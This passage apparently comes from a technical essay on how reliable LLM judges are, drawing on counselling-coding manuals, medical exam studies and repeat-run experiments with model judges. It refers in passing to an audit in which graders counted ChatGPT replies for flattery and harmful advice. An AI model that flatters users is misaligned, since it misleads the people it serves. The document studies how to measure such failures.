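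The behaviour counts cover ten kinds of utterance, including questions, giving information, persuading and confronting. An utterance is one complete thought, and a volley is everything the counsellor says before the client speaks again. Coders give each utterance at most one code and count each code at most once per volley, so four questions in a row count as one. Two of the codes are for reflections, in which the counsellor says back something the client has said. If a client is angry about a relative's third speeding ticket in three months, "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection, while "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one because it adds meaning.

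The graders in the ChatGPT audit had to decide for themselves where one incident of flattery ended and the next began. MITI coders have default rules for unclear cases. If they are unsure whether to split a volley, they don't. If they can't tell whether a reflection is simple or complex, they code it as simple, and if they can't tell persuasion from neutral information, they code it as information. The last rule is meant to set a high bar for persuasion, which is one of the two failures on the list (the other is confrontation). It probably makes coders more consistent, but it also biases the failure count downward.

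Moyers and colleagues don't expect the counts to capture everything. Much good practice gets no code, and some persuasion goes uncoded when it occurs in the same utterance as persuasion with the client's permission. In both cases, they tell coders to use the global scores to account for what the counts miss.

### Ratios instead of totals

Coders usually convert the counts into summary ratios. With $SR$ simple reflections, $CR$ complex reflections and $Q$ questions, two of them are

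$$\text{R:Q} = \frac{SR + CR}{Q}, \qquad \%CR = \frac{CR}{SR + CR}$$

Older versions of the MITI also have a percentage of open questions and a percentage of adherent behaviour. The latter divides the utterances that follow the method, such as asking permission before giving advice, by those plus the non-adherent ones, such as advising without permission:

$$\%MIA = \frac{MIA}{MIA + MINA}$$

A ratio removes the effect of session length, but it also hides the amount of evidence. A session with one reflection and one question gets the same R:Q as a session with twenty of each. The manual suggests an R:Q of 1 as fair and 2 as good, but these thresholds are expert opinion, without data on how well they identify good counsellors. The manual suggests no thresholds for the totals of adherent and non-adherent behaviour.

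### The Camden sessions

The clearest side-by-side figures come from a weight-loss trial in London. In *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* (Noble, Godfrey and colleagues, 2018), two raters scored 22 recorded consultations between health advisors and overweight adults. They used an earlier version of the MITI with five global ratings, including evocation (drawing out the client's own reasons) and direction (keeping to the subject of weight). The raters practised on 18 other sessions in batches of five and discussed their differences after each batch. They gave the global ratings first, then made the counts in a separate pass.

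| Measure | Rater 1 mean | Rater 2 mean | Intraclass correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global: direction | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
| Global: empathy | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.53 | −0.14 to 0.80 |
| Global: collaboration | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.37 | −0.52 to 0.74 |
| Global: evocation | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.34 | −0.58 to 0.73 |
| Count: giving information | 12.3 | 9.1 | 0.86 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| Count: simple reflections | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
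| Count: adherent behaviour | 6.5 | 7.8 | 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.92 |
| Count: closed questions | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.65 | 0.16 to 0.85 |
| Count: complex reflections | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.11 to 0.85 |
| Count: open questions | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.53 | −0.13 to 0.81 |
| Count: non-adherent behaviour | 8.2 | 4.8 | 0.37 | −0.52 to 0.74 |

The fifth global rating, support for the client's autonomy, was so unreliable that Noble and colleagues give no coefficient for it.

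The counts look better overall, but the count closest to a tally of failures, non-adherent behaviour, has the same coefficient and interval as the collaboration rating. With 22 sessions, the intervals are so wide that the data are compatible with anything from no agreement on non-adherent behaviour to fairly good agreement.

The coefficients also flatter a lone coder, because they describe the average of two raters' scores. If $R$ is the reliability of that average, the reliability of a single rater is

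$$r_1 = \frac{R}{2 - R}$$

which lowers 0.83 to 0.71 and 0.37 to 0.23. A model judge that scores each text once is in the position of the single rater.

The coefficients also don't measure differences in leniency, because Noble and colleagues chose the version that tests only whether raters put the sessions in a consistent order and spacing. One rater found an average of 8.2 non-adherent utterances per session and the other 4.8. Calculated from the raters' average counts, the percentage of adherent behaviour is 44% for the first rater and 62% for the second. Both are far below the 90% that the MITI then required for beginning proficiency, so the advisors fall short on either rater's counts, but the raters would have disagreed if the threshold had been 50%. The ratio of reflections to questions, also calculated from average counts, is almost the same for both raters, at about 1.2.

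The trouble with non-adherent behaviour probably arises because the failure depends on context. Rarity doesn't explain it, since both raters flagged plenty of cases. Advice counts against a counsellor only if the client has neither asked for it nor agreed to hear it. Under the current manual, such permission can last for several minutes, so the coder must remember it and judge whether it still applies. The two human graders in the ChatGPT audit likewise agreed far better on referrals to help than on sycophancy or harmful advice.

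The weak global ratings may be partly due to the sessions themselves. The standard deviations for collaboration were 0.9 and 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 and 1.1 for direction. The recordings include only five advisors, all with the same short training. If they were about equally collaborative, even careful raters would get a low coefficient. This explanation does not apply to the non-adherent count, which varied a great deal from session to session.

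The same two raters also scored the same sessions on a separate seven-point scale for the bond between advisor and client, with descriptions for four of the points. Empathy had a reliability of 0.79 on this scale, compared with 0.53 on the MITI. The extra levels may not be the cause, because the definitions and practice sessions also differed, and the intervals overlap. Reliability also varied widely within the seven-point scale, from 0.81 for warmth to 0.07 for the therapist's communication style. The quality being graded therefore mattered at least as much as whether the raters graded or counted.

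### Other teams of coders

A trial of CHOICE, a programme on alcohol and drugs for young teenagers, gives the strongest support for counting. In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, Chinman, Ebener and colleagues (2018) studied its delivery at 29 youth club sites in and around Los Angeles, where club staff ran the sessions in the style of motivational interviewing. To check the eight observers, the researchers had them all rate 16 videotaped sessions and compared the results with "master ratings" by the programme's trainer. For the measures derived from counts, every observer's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.88 and 0.93. The researchers dropped the five global ratings because their reliability was too low, but they don't report the figures.

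The remaining measures were good enough to detect a difference between sites. In the second year, 95% of the relevant utterances were adherent at sites that had received extra support in running the programme, against 81% at the others. But the alphas are for ratios, not raw failure counts, and they measure how closely observers reproduced one trainer's scores. The observers also graded whether staff carried out each activity in a session not at all, partially or fully. Alpha for these grades ranged from 0.50 to 0.91, with a median of 0.70, so small graded judgements about one activity at a time were reasonably reliable.

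*Intervention Fidelity of Telephone Motivational Interviewing* (Mesters, van Keulen and colleagues, 2022) reports on Dutch telephone counselling about exercise and diet, with 94 double-coded sessions. Reliability was fair to good for most measures but lower for direction (0.35), simple reflections (0.32) and the percentage of complex reflections (0.23). In Camden, by contrast, direction and simple reflections were among the most reliable measures.

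The percentage of complex reflections is fragile because a disagreement between two coders about whether a reflection is simple or complex changes the numerator but not the denominator. In a session with five reflections, one such disagreement changes the percentage by 20 points but doesn't affect the ratio of reflections to questions.

People can agree on an overall impression of a counselling session, at least in some teams. *Assessing the Integrity of Motivational Interviewing Interventions* (Moyers, Martin and colleagues, 2003) studied the MITI's predecessor, the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code, using 86 recorded sessions with smokers. Intraclass correlations were good to excellent for 75% of the global ratings. Training probably explains part of this agreement. *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* notes that MITI coders generally need more than 40 hours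 of initial training, and probably weekly group practice after that.

The scores should also be related to whether clients change. In the Camden study, neither the overall global rating nor the ratios differed significantly between the 11 participants who lost at least 5% of their weight and the 11 who didn't, but the groups may have been too small to reveal a real effect. In Mesters and colleagues' data on 232 participants, a higher percentage of adherent utterances was associated with larger gains in exercise and fruit consumption, which favours the count. Contrary to their expectation, a higher global rating for the "spirit" of motivational interviewing was associated with less progress in vegetable consumption. With three outcomes and many candidate predictors, one unexpected result could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence against global ratings.

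### Checklists and global ratings in medical examinations

Medical educators have argued about a similar choice for decades. In a clinical skills examination, students perform a task at each of a series of stations, such as inserting a drip or taking a patient's history. An examiner can tick off the required actions on a checklist, which doesn't count repeated actions, or grade the performance on a global rating scale.

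*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) found 45 studies that used both formats to assess the same skills in simulations, with 1,819 trainees in all. It pooled estimates of three kinds of reliability.

| Pooled reliability | Global rating scales | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Between items on the form | 0.92 | 0.66 |
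| Between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed with each other almost equally well using checklists and global scales. Global scales were more consistent between items and between stations, but those results are harder to interpret. High consistency between the items of a global scale may mean that they all measure one underlying skill, or that an examiner who is impressed by a student marks every item up. The checklist figure for consistency between items comes from four studies, with an interval from 0 to 0.84. Checklists were also at a disadvantage in the comparison between stations, because each task needs a new checklist, while nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale at every one.

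The two formats correlated at 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variance. That may overstate their similarity, because in 39 of the 45 studies the same person completed both forms, and one score can influence the other. Ilgen and colleagues could not estimate how much, because the studies did not consistently report which form came first. Many studies also deliberately mixed beginners with experienced doctors, which makes agreement easier under either format. Both formats usually separated the levels of training about equally well, and where one did better, it was typically the global scale.

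Nearly all of these studies concerned technical procedures, which are a long way from judging a conversation. *Ready to run the wards*, a follow-up study of 24 future doctors, covers both kinds of task. These are the rank correlations between raters:

| Task | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a drip | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Presenting a case | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Physical examination | 0.57 | 0.44 |
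| Taking a history | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The formats never differ by more than 0.13, while the tasks differ by more than 0.4 under either format. Taking a history, which is mostly conversation, has the lowest checklist figure and almost the lowest global one. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, likewise concluded that communication skills are harder to assess reliably than clinical skills when both are treated as traits that hold across situations.

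In some studies the checklist was clearly worse. *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation* reports that two experts who rated trainees on a model for breast reconstruction surgery had a reliability of 0.575 with a checklist and 0.820 with a global scale. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which covers 144 doctors, the checklist had poor reliability and correlated at only 0.19 with the global rating. The global rating correlated weakly with a written knowledge test (0.27), while the checklist did not correlate significantly with it. A doctor can perform every listed action and still handle an emergency badly, for instance by acting too late or in the wrong order.

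### Two formats for appraising staff

Industrial psychologists had a similar dispute about how supervisors should rate employees. In 1963, Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales. People who know the job supply examples of good and bad conduct and sort them by quality, and the most suitable examples are used to describe the levels of a scale. The supervisor chooses the level that fits the employee. In 1977, Gary Latham and Kenneth Wexley introduced behavioural observation scales, which list specific behaviours. The supervisor marks how often the employee shows each one, from almost never to almost always.

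Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed the research on performance ratings in 1980 and found that the choice of format made little consistent difference. They urged researchers to stop comparing formats and to study how raters reach a judgement.

Raters using observation scales estimate how often a behaviour occurred instead of counting each instance. A supervisor who marks that an employee "often" helps colleagues is relying on months of memories, and a good general impression can raise the estimate. A model judge that read a transcript once and guessed how many times the chatbot flattered the user would be open to the same error. If a judge must quote each incident, as GPT-5 had to in the ChatGPT audit, a person can check the count against the text.

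### What could carry over to a model judge

Problems with the definitions should also affect model judges. If the rubric leaves the border between advice and information unclear, a model can't locate it any better than a person can. A judge's instructions could easily include default rules like those in the MITI manual. A judge that has to flag unwanted advice also needs to see the earlier turns, since the user may have asked for it. Leniency and too little variety among the texts have the same effects with a model judge as with human coders, because those effects are arithmetic.

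Other difficulties are specific to human coders. When Moyers and colleagues tried segments longer than 20 minutes, coders struggled to stay attentive and to form a global judgement from so much material, and uninterrupted time was hard to find in a busy clinic. Counting takes a person far more work than giving a single grade, but this is a weaker practical objection when the coder is a model, which doesn't tire or need to set aside time. A model may still be unable to form a sound overall judgement of a very long conversation, and researchers have to test that on models directly.

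The manual tells human coders to listen to the tone of voice when they decide whether a remark is confrontational, so a judge that reads only the words of a counselling session is at a disadvantage. When a chatbot communicates in writing, the transcript is complete. In *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), trained human coders applied the MITI to a health-coaching chatbot, and 93% of the behaviour codes were neutral or consistent with motivational interviewing.

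The coders' training is harder to transfer to a model judge, which usually gets only the written instructions. The high alphas in the CHOICE trial and the better figures from Camden were for coders who had practised together or learned from the same trainer, and some of their agreement came from that shared experience rather than the manual. To get the same benefit, developers would have to write down how coders resolve individual cases in their meetings and add those decisions to the rubric.

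One advantage of model judges in comparing the two methods is that a developer can ask for the band score and the count in separate runs, so that neither affects the other. A human coder who has just counted a counsellor's failures still remembers them when giving a global rating, which is a weakness of most of the medical studies.

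## Does the same judge give the same answer twice?

A developer can measure a model judge's repeat consistency simply by sending it the same text and rubric again.

### Why runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

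$T$ is the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a judge scoring flattery at temperature 1 gives level 2 a probability of 0.45, level 3 0.40 and level 4 0.15. Two runs would return the same level 38.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.526, 0.416 and 0.058. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so every run returns level 2.

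The judge is no surer of the 2 than it was before. Another judge that gives level 2 a probability of 0.99 returns the same score, so the scores alone don't distinguish the two judges. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the most probable score with the average of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities, which is 2.70 in the example above. Across four judges, including GPT-4o, the average predicted human preferences more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored single replies from 1 to 9, using the average raised its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Some of the gain came from the 17% of pairs in which both replies had the same most probable score. The weighted average chose correctly in 72% of those pairs.

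Those GPT-4o figures are for a judge that gave its score immediately. Many judges write out their reasoning first, which largely determines the score. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was 0.103 of the scale's range without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The uncertainty is then in the reasoning, which can change on the next run and lead to a different score.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical results on a provider's servers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, with all runs on one day and a fixed version of the judge. When the judge reasoned first, an unchanged rerun altered the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 17.7% to 21.2% of prompts, depending on the instructions. When it returned only a verdict, the outcome changed on 2.0% to 7.0% of prompts.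 But removing the reasoning and some other steps from the default instructions raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order can depend on what else the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can affect which one the judge picks, and all the text that follows may differ. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) proposes this explanation without testing it, but does measure how much the judges' verdicts vary. Four judges each evaluated the answers of ten chatbots ten times at temperature zero. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, they compared each answer with a fixed baseline answer, and on MT-Bench they scored each answer from 1 to 10.

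| Judge | Arena-Hard: two runs give different verdicts | MT-Bench: two runs differ on which chatbot scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 12.15% |

All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026. The more capable models weren't always more consistent, since the smallest Claude model gave the same answer most often. The rates at which the judges changed their answers may also be too low, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the judge again.

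An average flip rate doesn't show how unevenly verdict changes are spread across comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

### Repeat consistency with sampling switched on

Haldar and Hockenmaier used a temperature of 0.6 and ran three open-weight judges three times each on three tasks. In SummaC, the judge says whether or not a summary is consistent with its source article. In SummEval, it grades summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. On MT-Bench, it chooses between two chatbots or declares a tie. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs:

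| Judge | SummaC (yes/no) | MT-Bench (choice of two or tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3 was the most consistent of the three judges, but it gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Using up to ten runs in early trials did not noticeably change the coefficients, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning improved them.

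How well the judges repeated their 1-to-5 grades depended on the criterion. DeepSeek and Qwen3 did well on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges did badly on fluency. Part of any difference in alpha between criteria or tasks may come from the texts and the scales rather than the judges.

That problem also limits the most direct test of which scales give the most repeatable ratings. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) had five models rate texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 texts for each quality. Each judge gave five ratings per text at temperature 1, on four scales. The judges were more consistent when rating from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10 than when answering yes or no or choosing from five worded options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", except for Mistral-Instruct, which was consistent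 on every scale.

Alpha treats a change from 3 to 4 as partial agreement but a change from yes to no as complete disagreement, so the finding is weaker evidence than it seems for preferring grades to the yes/no flags that make up a count. The worded options were only degrees of agreement, so the result does not show that full level descriptions make scores less stable. Longer definitions of the quality being rated tended to help. The judges were GPT-3.5 and four models with 7 billion parameters, and the ranking of the scales may well differ with newer models.

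A judge can give highly consistent scores across repeated runs even on a very fine scale. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) used a scale of 0 to 100 with descriptions for five ranges, such as 21 to 40. Two small judges running on local hardware each scored 300 answers three times, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
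| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the weak correlations, since any two raters' scores correlated at 0.967 on average. On mathematics questions, LLaMA's scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.026). The judge that repeated its scores more often was also less accurate. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature. If it was zero, the near-perfect repetition mainly reflects that setting and is little evidence of the judges' confidence.

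### How much a count varies between runs

With a count, the variation between runs can be worked out from the individual flags. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the judge flags utterance $i$ on a given run and 0 if it does not, and let $p_i$ be the probability of a flag. Since $X_i$ is always 0 or 1, $X_i^2$ equals $X_i$, and both have the average $p_i$. The variance of one flag is therefore $p_i - p_i^2$, or $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the flags are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the count $C$:

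$$\text{Var}(C) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

Independence means that, within a run, a flag on one utterance does not make a flag on another more or less likely. This is plausible when each utterance goes to the judge in a separate call.

Suppose a conversation has 20 utterances. Four are clear flattery, four are borderline, and twelve are innocent.

| Utterances | Chance of a flag | Expected flags | Variance |
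|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clear | 0.95 | 3.80 | 0.19 |
| 4 borderline | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 innocent | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| All 20 | | 6.04 | 1.43 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 1.43, or about 1.19 flags. The four borderline utterances account for 70% of the variance, so a rule that settled such cases would do more for consistency than anything else. The chances of each total are:

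| Count on one run | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 23% | 33% | 24% | 9% | 3% |

Two runs of the judge return the same number of flags 23% of the time, and their counts differ by at most one 63% of the time. They flag exactly the same utterances in fewer than 3% of cases, but on an average utterance the judge gives the same verdict twice 86% of the time. These figures all describe one judge, so a "consistency" percentage is hard to interpret unless its author says what had to match.

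An exact match is a strict test for a count, because it treats 6 and 7 as a disagreement. If the expected counts of different conversations have a standard deviation of 3 flags, and each conversation has the same run-to-run variance as this one, the intraclass correlation is 9 / (9 + 1.43), or 0.86. The average over many texts varies less between runs. For 100 conversations like this one, its standard deviation is 0.12 flags.

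A developer can estimate the variance of the count without knowing the probabilities by running the judge twice over a large set of conversations and halving the average number of flags that differ per conversation. Two runs disagree about an utterance with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is twice the variance of that utterance's flag, so if the flags are independent, the variance of the count is half the expected number of disagreements. In the example, two runs differ on 2.85 utterances on average.

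### Why bands repeat well or badly

If the developer groups the same counts into bands, the judge stays the same, but the chance that two runs agree now depends on where the boundary between bands lies. Each distance below is the gap between the expected count of 6.04 and a boundary halfway between two whole numbers.

| Bands | Distance to the boundary | Two runs give the same band |
|---|---|---|
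| 0–6 and 7 or more | 0.46 | 55% |
| 0–7 and 8 or more | 1.46 | 81% |
| 0–8 and 9 or more | 2.46 | 97% |
| 0–9 and 10 or more | 3.46 | 99.7% |

The same thing happens on a scale with several bands of equal width. If one band covers counts of 4 to 8, two runs agree 94% of the time. If the boundaries move so that the bands cover 2 to 6 and 7 to 11, agreement falls to 55%.

A judge that gives a band score directly, without adding up flags, should behave similarly. It will give a 2 on almost every run to a text that clearly fits level 2, but a text that falls between levels 2 and 3 may get either score. The second bakery conversation, in which 16 useful replies precede four flattering ones, is likely to get inconsistent scores.

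Yorke's experiment measures this effect, though for comparisons between two answers instead of grades. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, using five verdicts that ranged from a strong preference for one model to a strong preference for the other. Yorke coded the verdicts from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. An average of zero counted as a tie, and any other average counted as a win for one of the models. The distance from zero came from a separate run of the same judge.

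| Distance from a tie | Outcome changed on an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Repeatability depends on the texts as well as the judge. A judge will reverse its verdicts more often when it compares two similar versions of a chatbot than when it compares a good chatbot with a bad one, because more of the cases are close.

Most of these reversals cancel out in the total. Between the first two runs with the default instructions, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. The overall scores from three runs were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Even differences this small can change a model's rank when its competitors have similar scores. On a leaderboard of 28 models, the same model placed 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

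*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports a similar limit for GPT-4o Mini, which judged 200 cases per task ten times on measures such as factual correctness. The 95% intervals for the averages were narrow, between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, but about as wide as the usual gap between neighbouring models.

### When one call produces all the flags

It is cheaper to give the judge a whole conversation and ask for every instance of flattery at once. The flags are then no longer independent, and the formula needs a second term:

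$$\text{Var}(C) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

The covariance is positive when the judge tends to flag two utterances together. In the example, the four borderline remarks might all be compliments on the user's questions. If the judge classifies such compliments consistently within a run but not between runs, it flags all four as flattery or none. The expected count is still 6.04, but the variance rises from 1.43 to 4.43 and the standard deviation from 1.19 to 2.10. About half of the runs give a count near 4 and the other half a count near 8, so hardly any give 6, the whole number closest to the average.

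The share of runs within one flag of each other falls from 63% to 46%, but the rate of exact matches stays at about a quarter, so it would not reveal the problem. This is an extreme case, and real correlations will usually be weaker.

Covariance can also be negative. If a judge tends to stop after listing a few problems, a flag early in the conversation makes a later one less likely. The total would then vary less from run to run than the simple formula predicts, even if the judge flagged different utterances each time.

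Few researchers have measured how well such counts repeat, and the most useful data come from machine translation. In *GEMBA-MQM V2*, Junczys-Dowmunt (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini list all the errors in a translated segment in one call and label each as critical, major or minor. A program then added 25 points for each critical error, 5 for each major one and 1 for most minor ones. One segment was a German translation of a headline about an artist whose pictures of land and water were at the centre of an exhibition. It mistranslated "water center" as a place, a *Wasserzentrum*. The judge assessed this translation ten times at a temperature of 0.4.

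| Runs | Critical | Major | Minor | Number of errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 runs | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 run | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| 1 run | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 55 |

In Junczys-Dowmunt's example of unstable annotation, the weighted total varies from 6 to 55 across runs, but the number of errors is always 2 or 3. Nearly all of the instability comes from severity, because the weights are so heavy that moving one error from major to critical changes the total a lot. Runs with the same count can still disagree, since two runs that each find two errors may not have found the same two.

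This segment was chosen as an illustration, but scores also varied across the test sets for three language pairs. The highest and lowest weighted totals for the same segment sometimes differed by several hundred points. Junczys-Dowmunt does not report how often the unweighted counts matched, which would be the best test of the formula above.

*ListQA* (2026) tests whether chatbots can produce complete lists of facts. Its judge matches the items in an answer to a reference list, a task that resembles counting but is not the same. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same score on all five runs to between 86.3% and 89.9% of 9,045 answers, depending on which chatbot wrote them. No chatbot's average score moved by more than 0.0017. The agreement is much higher than the 23% in the worked example, probably because it is easier to decide whether a list contains a given fact than whether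 a remark is flattery.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.54% agreement on single verdicts over five runs at temperature zero, for 12 judges and three prompts. But if a judge had a 95.54% chance of repeating its verdict on each utterance, independently of the others, two runs on a 20-utterance conversation would flag the same utterances only about 40% of the time.

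Sorting text into categories is also similar to flagging failures. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), three models each labelled material from software developers' communities ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied most. Its kappa with human labels ranged from 0.363 to 0.468, and a single run could have given either figure. But small changes in kappa would not prove that the labels were stable, because different mistakes on different runs can produce the same kappa.

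There does not seem to be a study in which one judge repeatedly scores the same conversations with both a band score and an utterance count, so existing results cannot show which method gives more consistent scores.

### Averaging several runs

If a single run has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ independent runs has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar{C}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

so four runs halve the standard deviation. This holds for band scores as well as counts. Users of a band score may prefer a majority vote, because it returns one of the levels and not a value such as 2.35. The table applies both methods to the worked example with independent flags. The votes are between two bands, with the boundary in one of two places.

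| Runs | Standard deviation of the average count | Same majority band, boundary between 6 and 7 | Same majority band, boundary between 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 55% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 60% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 65% | 98% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 72% | 99.8% |

Majority voting needs fewer runs to give a repeatable result when a text is further from the boundary between two bands. If the two bands are equally likely, no number of votes will make the result repeatable. Averaging still helps there, because a text that gets a 2 on half the runs and a 3 on the other half averages about 2.5, which correctly places it between the levels. For the same reason, a developer who wants to convert failure counts into bands should average the counts first. With five runs each and the boundary between 6 and 7, two such averages land in the same band about 69% of the time, compared with 65% for two majority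 votes.

Averaging repeated runs helps only if the runs can differ, and at temperature zero most repeat calls return the same answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared single runs at a temperature of 0.6, a majority vote over three such runs, and a run with sampling switched off. On SummaC, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on consistent summaries and accuracy on inconsistent ones.

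| Judge | Single run (average ± standard deviation) | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The majority vote was better for all three judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but the losses are no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs. A safer conclusion is that switching off sampling made the results repeatable but no more accurate.

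Averaging also helped most of the older judges tested by Lee and colleagues, who compared the judges' 1-to-5 scores with GPT-4 Turbo's, a weaker standard than human judgement. For harmlessness, averaging five scores raised Llama 2's correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, but Mistral's only from 0.64 to 0.65. Mistral's scores barely changed between runs, so there was little variation to remove.

For weighted error counts, Junczys-Dowmunt found that a plain average gave too much influence to runs in which the judge invented errors, and instead discarded extreme runs, sorted the rest from the fewest penalty points to the most, and gave the run at rank $r$ a weight of $1/r$. For the headline about the exhibition, this produced a penalty of 8.5, compared with a plain average of 16.85. Over the whole test set, single runs had an average correlation with human scores of 0.716 to 0.723, and the combined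 score reached 0.728, a small gain for ten times the computation. The benefit was clearest for individual segments, while some single runs ranked whole translation systems better than the combined score did.

Repeated runs on one afternoon also won't reveal changes the provider makes later. Junczys-Dowmunt got good results from GPT-4o in December 2024 but much worse ones in May 2025, under what appeared to be the same model name. Going back to an older, pinned version restored the original results.

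## How far does rewording the rubric move the result?

A judge that returns the same score on every run may still return a different one after a developer rewords the rubric. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the edit changed the criteria. If the developer writes "accurate" instead of "factually correct", lists the levels from 5 down to 1, or names them A to E, the criteria are the same and the scores should be too. Adding "or avoids criticising the user" to the definition of flattery does change the criteria, so some scores should change.

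### Separating wording from noise

Some scores would have changed on a second run even with the same wording. To account for this, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had each judge evaluate every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. Agreement between runs with the same wording is the baseline. The effect of rewording is the baseline minus the agreement between runs with different wordings.

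Suppose that for one text the judge returns label $k$ with probability $p_k$ under the first wording and $q_k$ under the second. Two runs with the first wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, two runs with the second agree with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$, and one run of each agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. The cost is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) - \sum_k p_k q_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

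It is zero only if both wordings produce the same probabilities.

Noise in the judge's answers can also hide the effect of rewording. If a judge always answers yes under one wording and always no under the other, the formula gives 1. It gives only 0.04 for a noisier judge that answers yes 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other, even though that judge's most likely answer also reverses.

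When Bellibatlu and colleagues called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly to grade summaries, it repeated its grade on 99.8% of items with the same rubric wording and on 79.2% with a different wording, a loss of 20.6 points. When they ran it inside an agent harness, software that sent it the items in batches of fifty, agreement fell to 68.4% with the same wording and 56.0% with a different one. The loss shrank to 12.4 points even though the judge had become less consistent in both cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from results where agreement with the same wording is below 90%, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

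### Paraphrases

JudgeSense contains 880 items with human labels and uses five instruction templates for each of four tasks. One pair of templates for factual correctness asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a yes/no answer. The 25 judges include Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, but no OpenAI model. All but one ran at temperature zero. These are the average losses:

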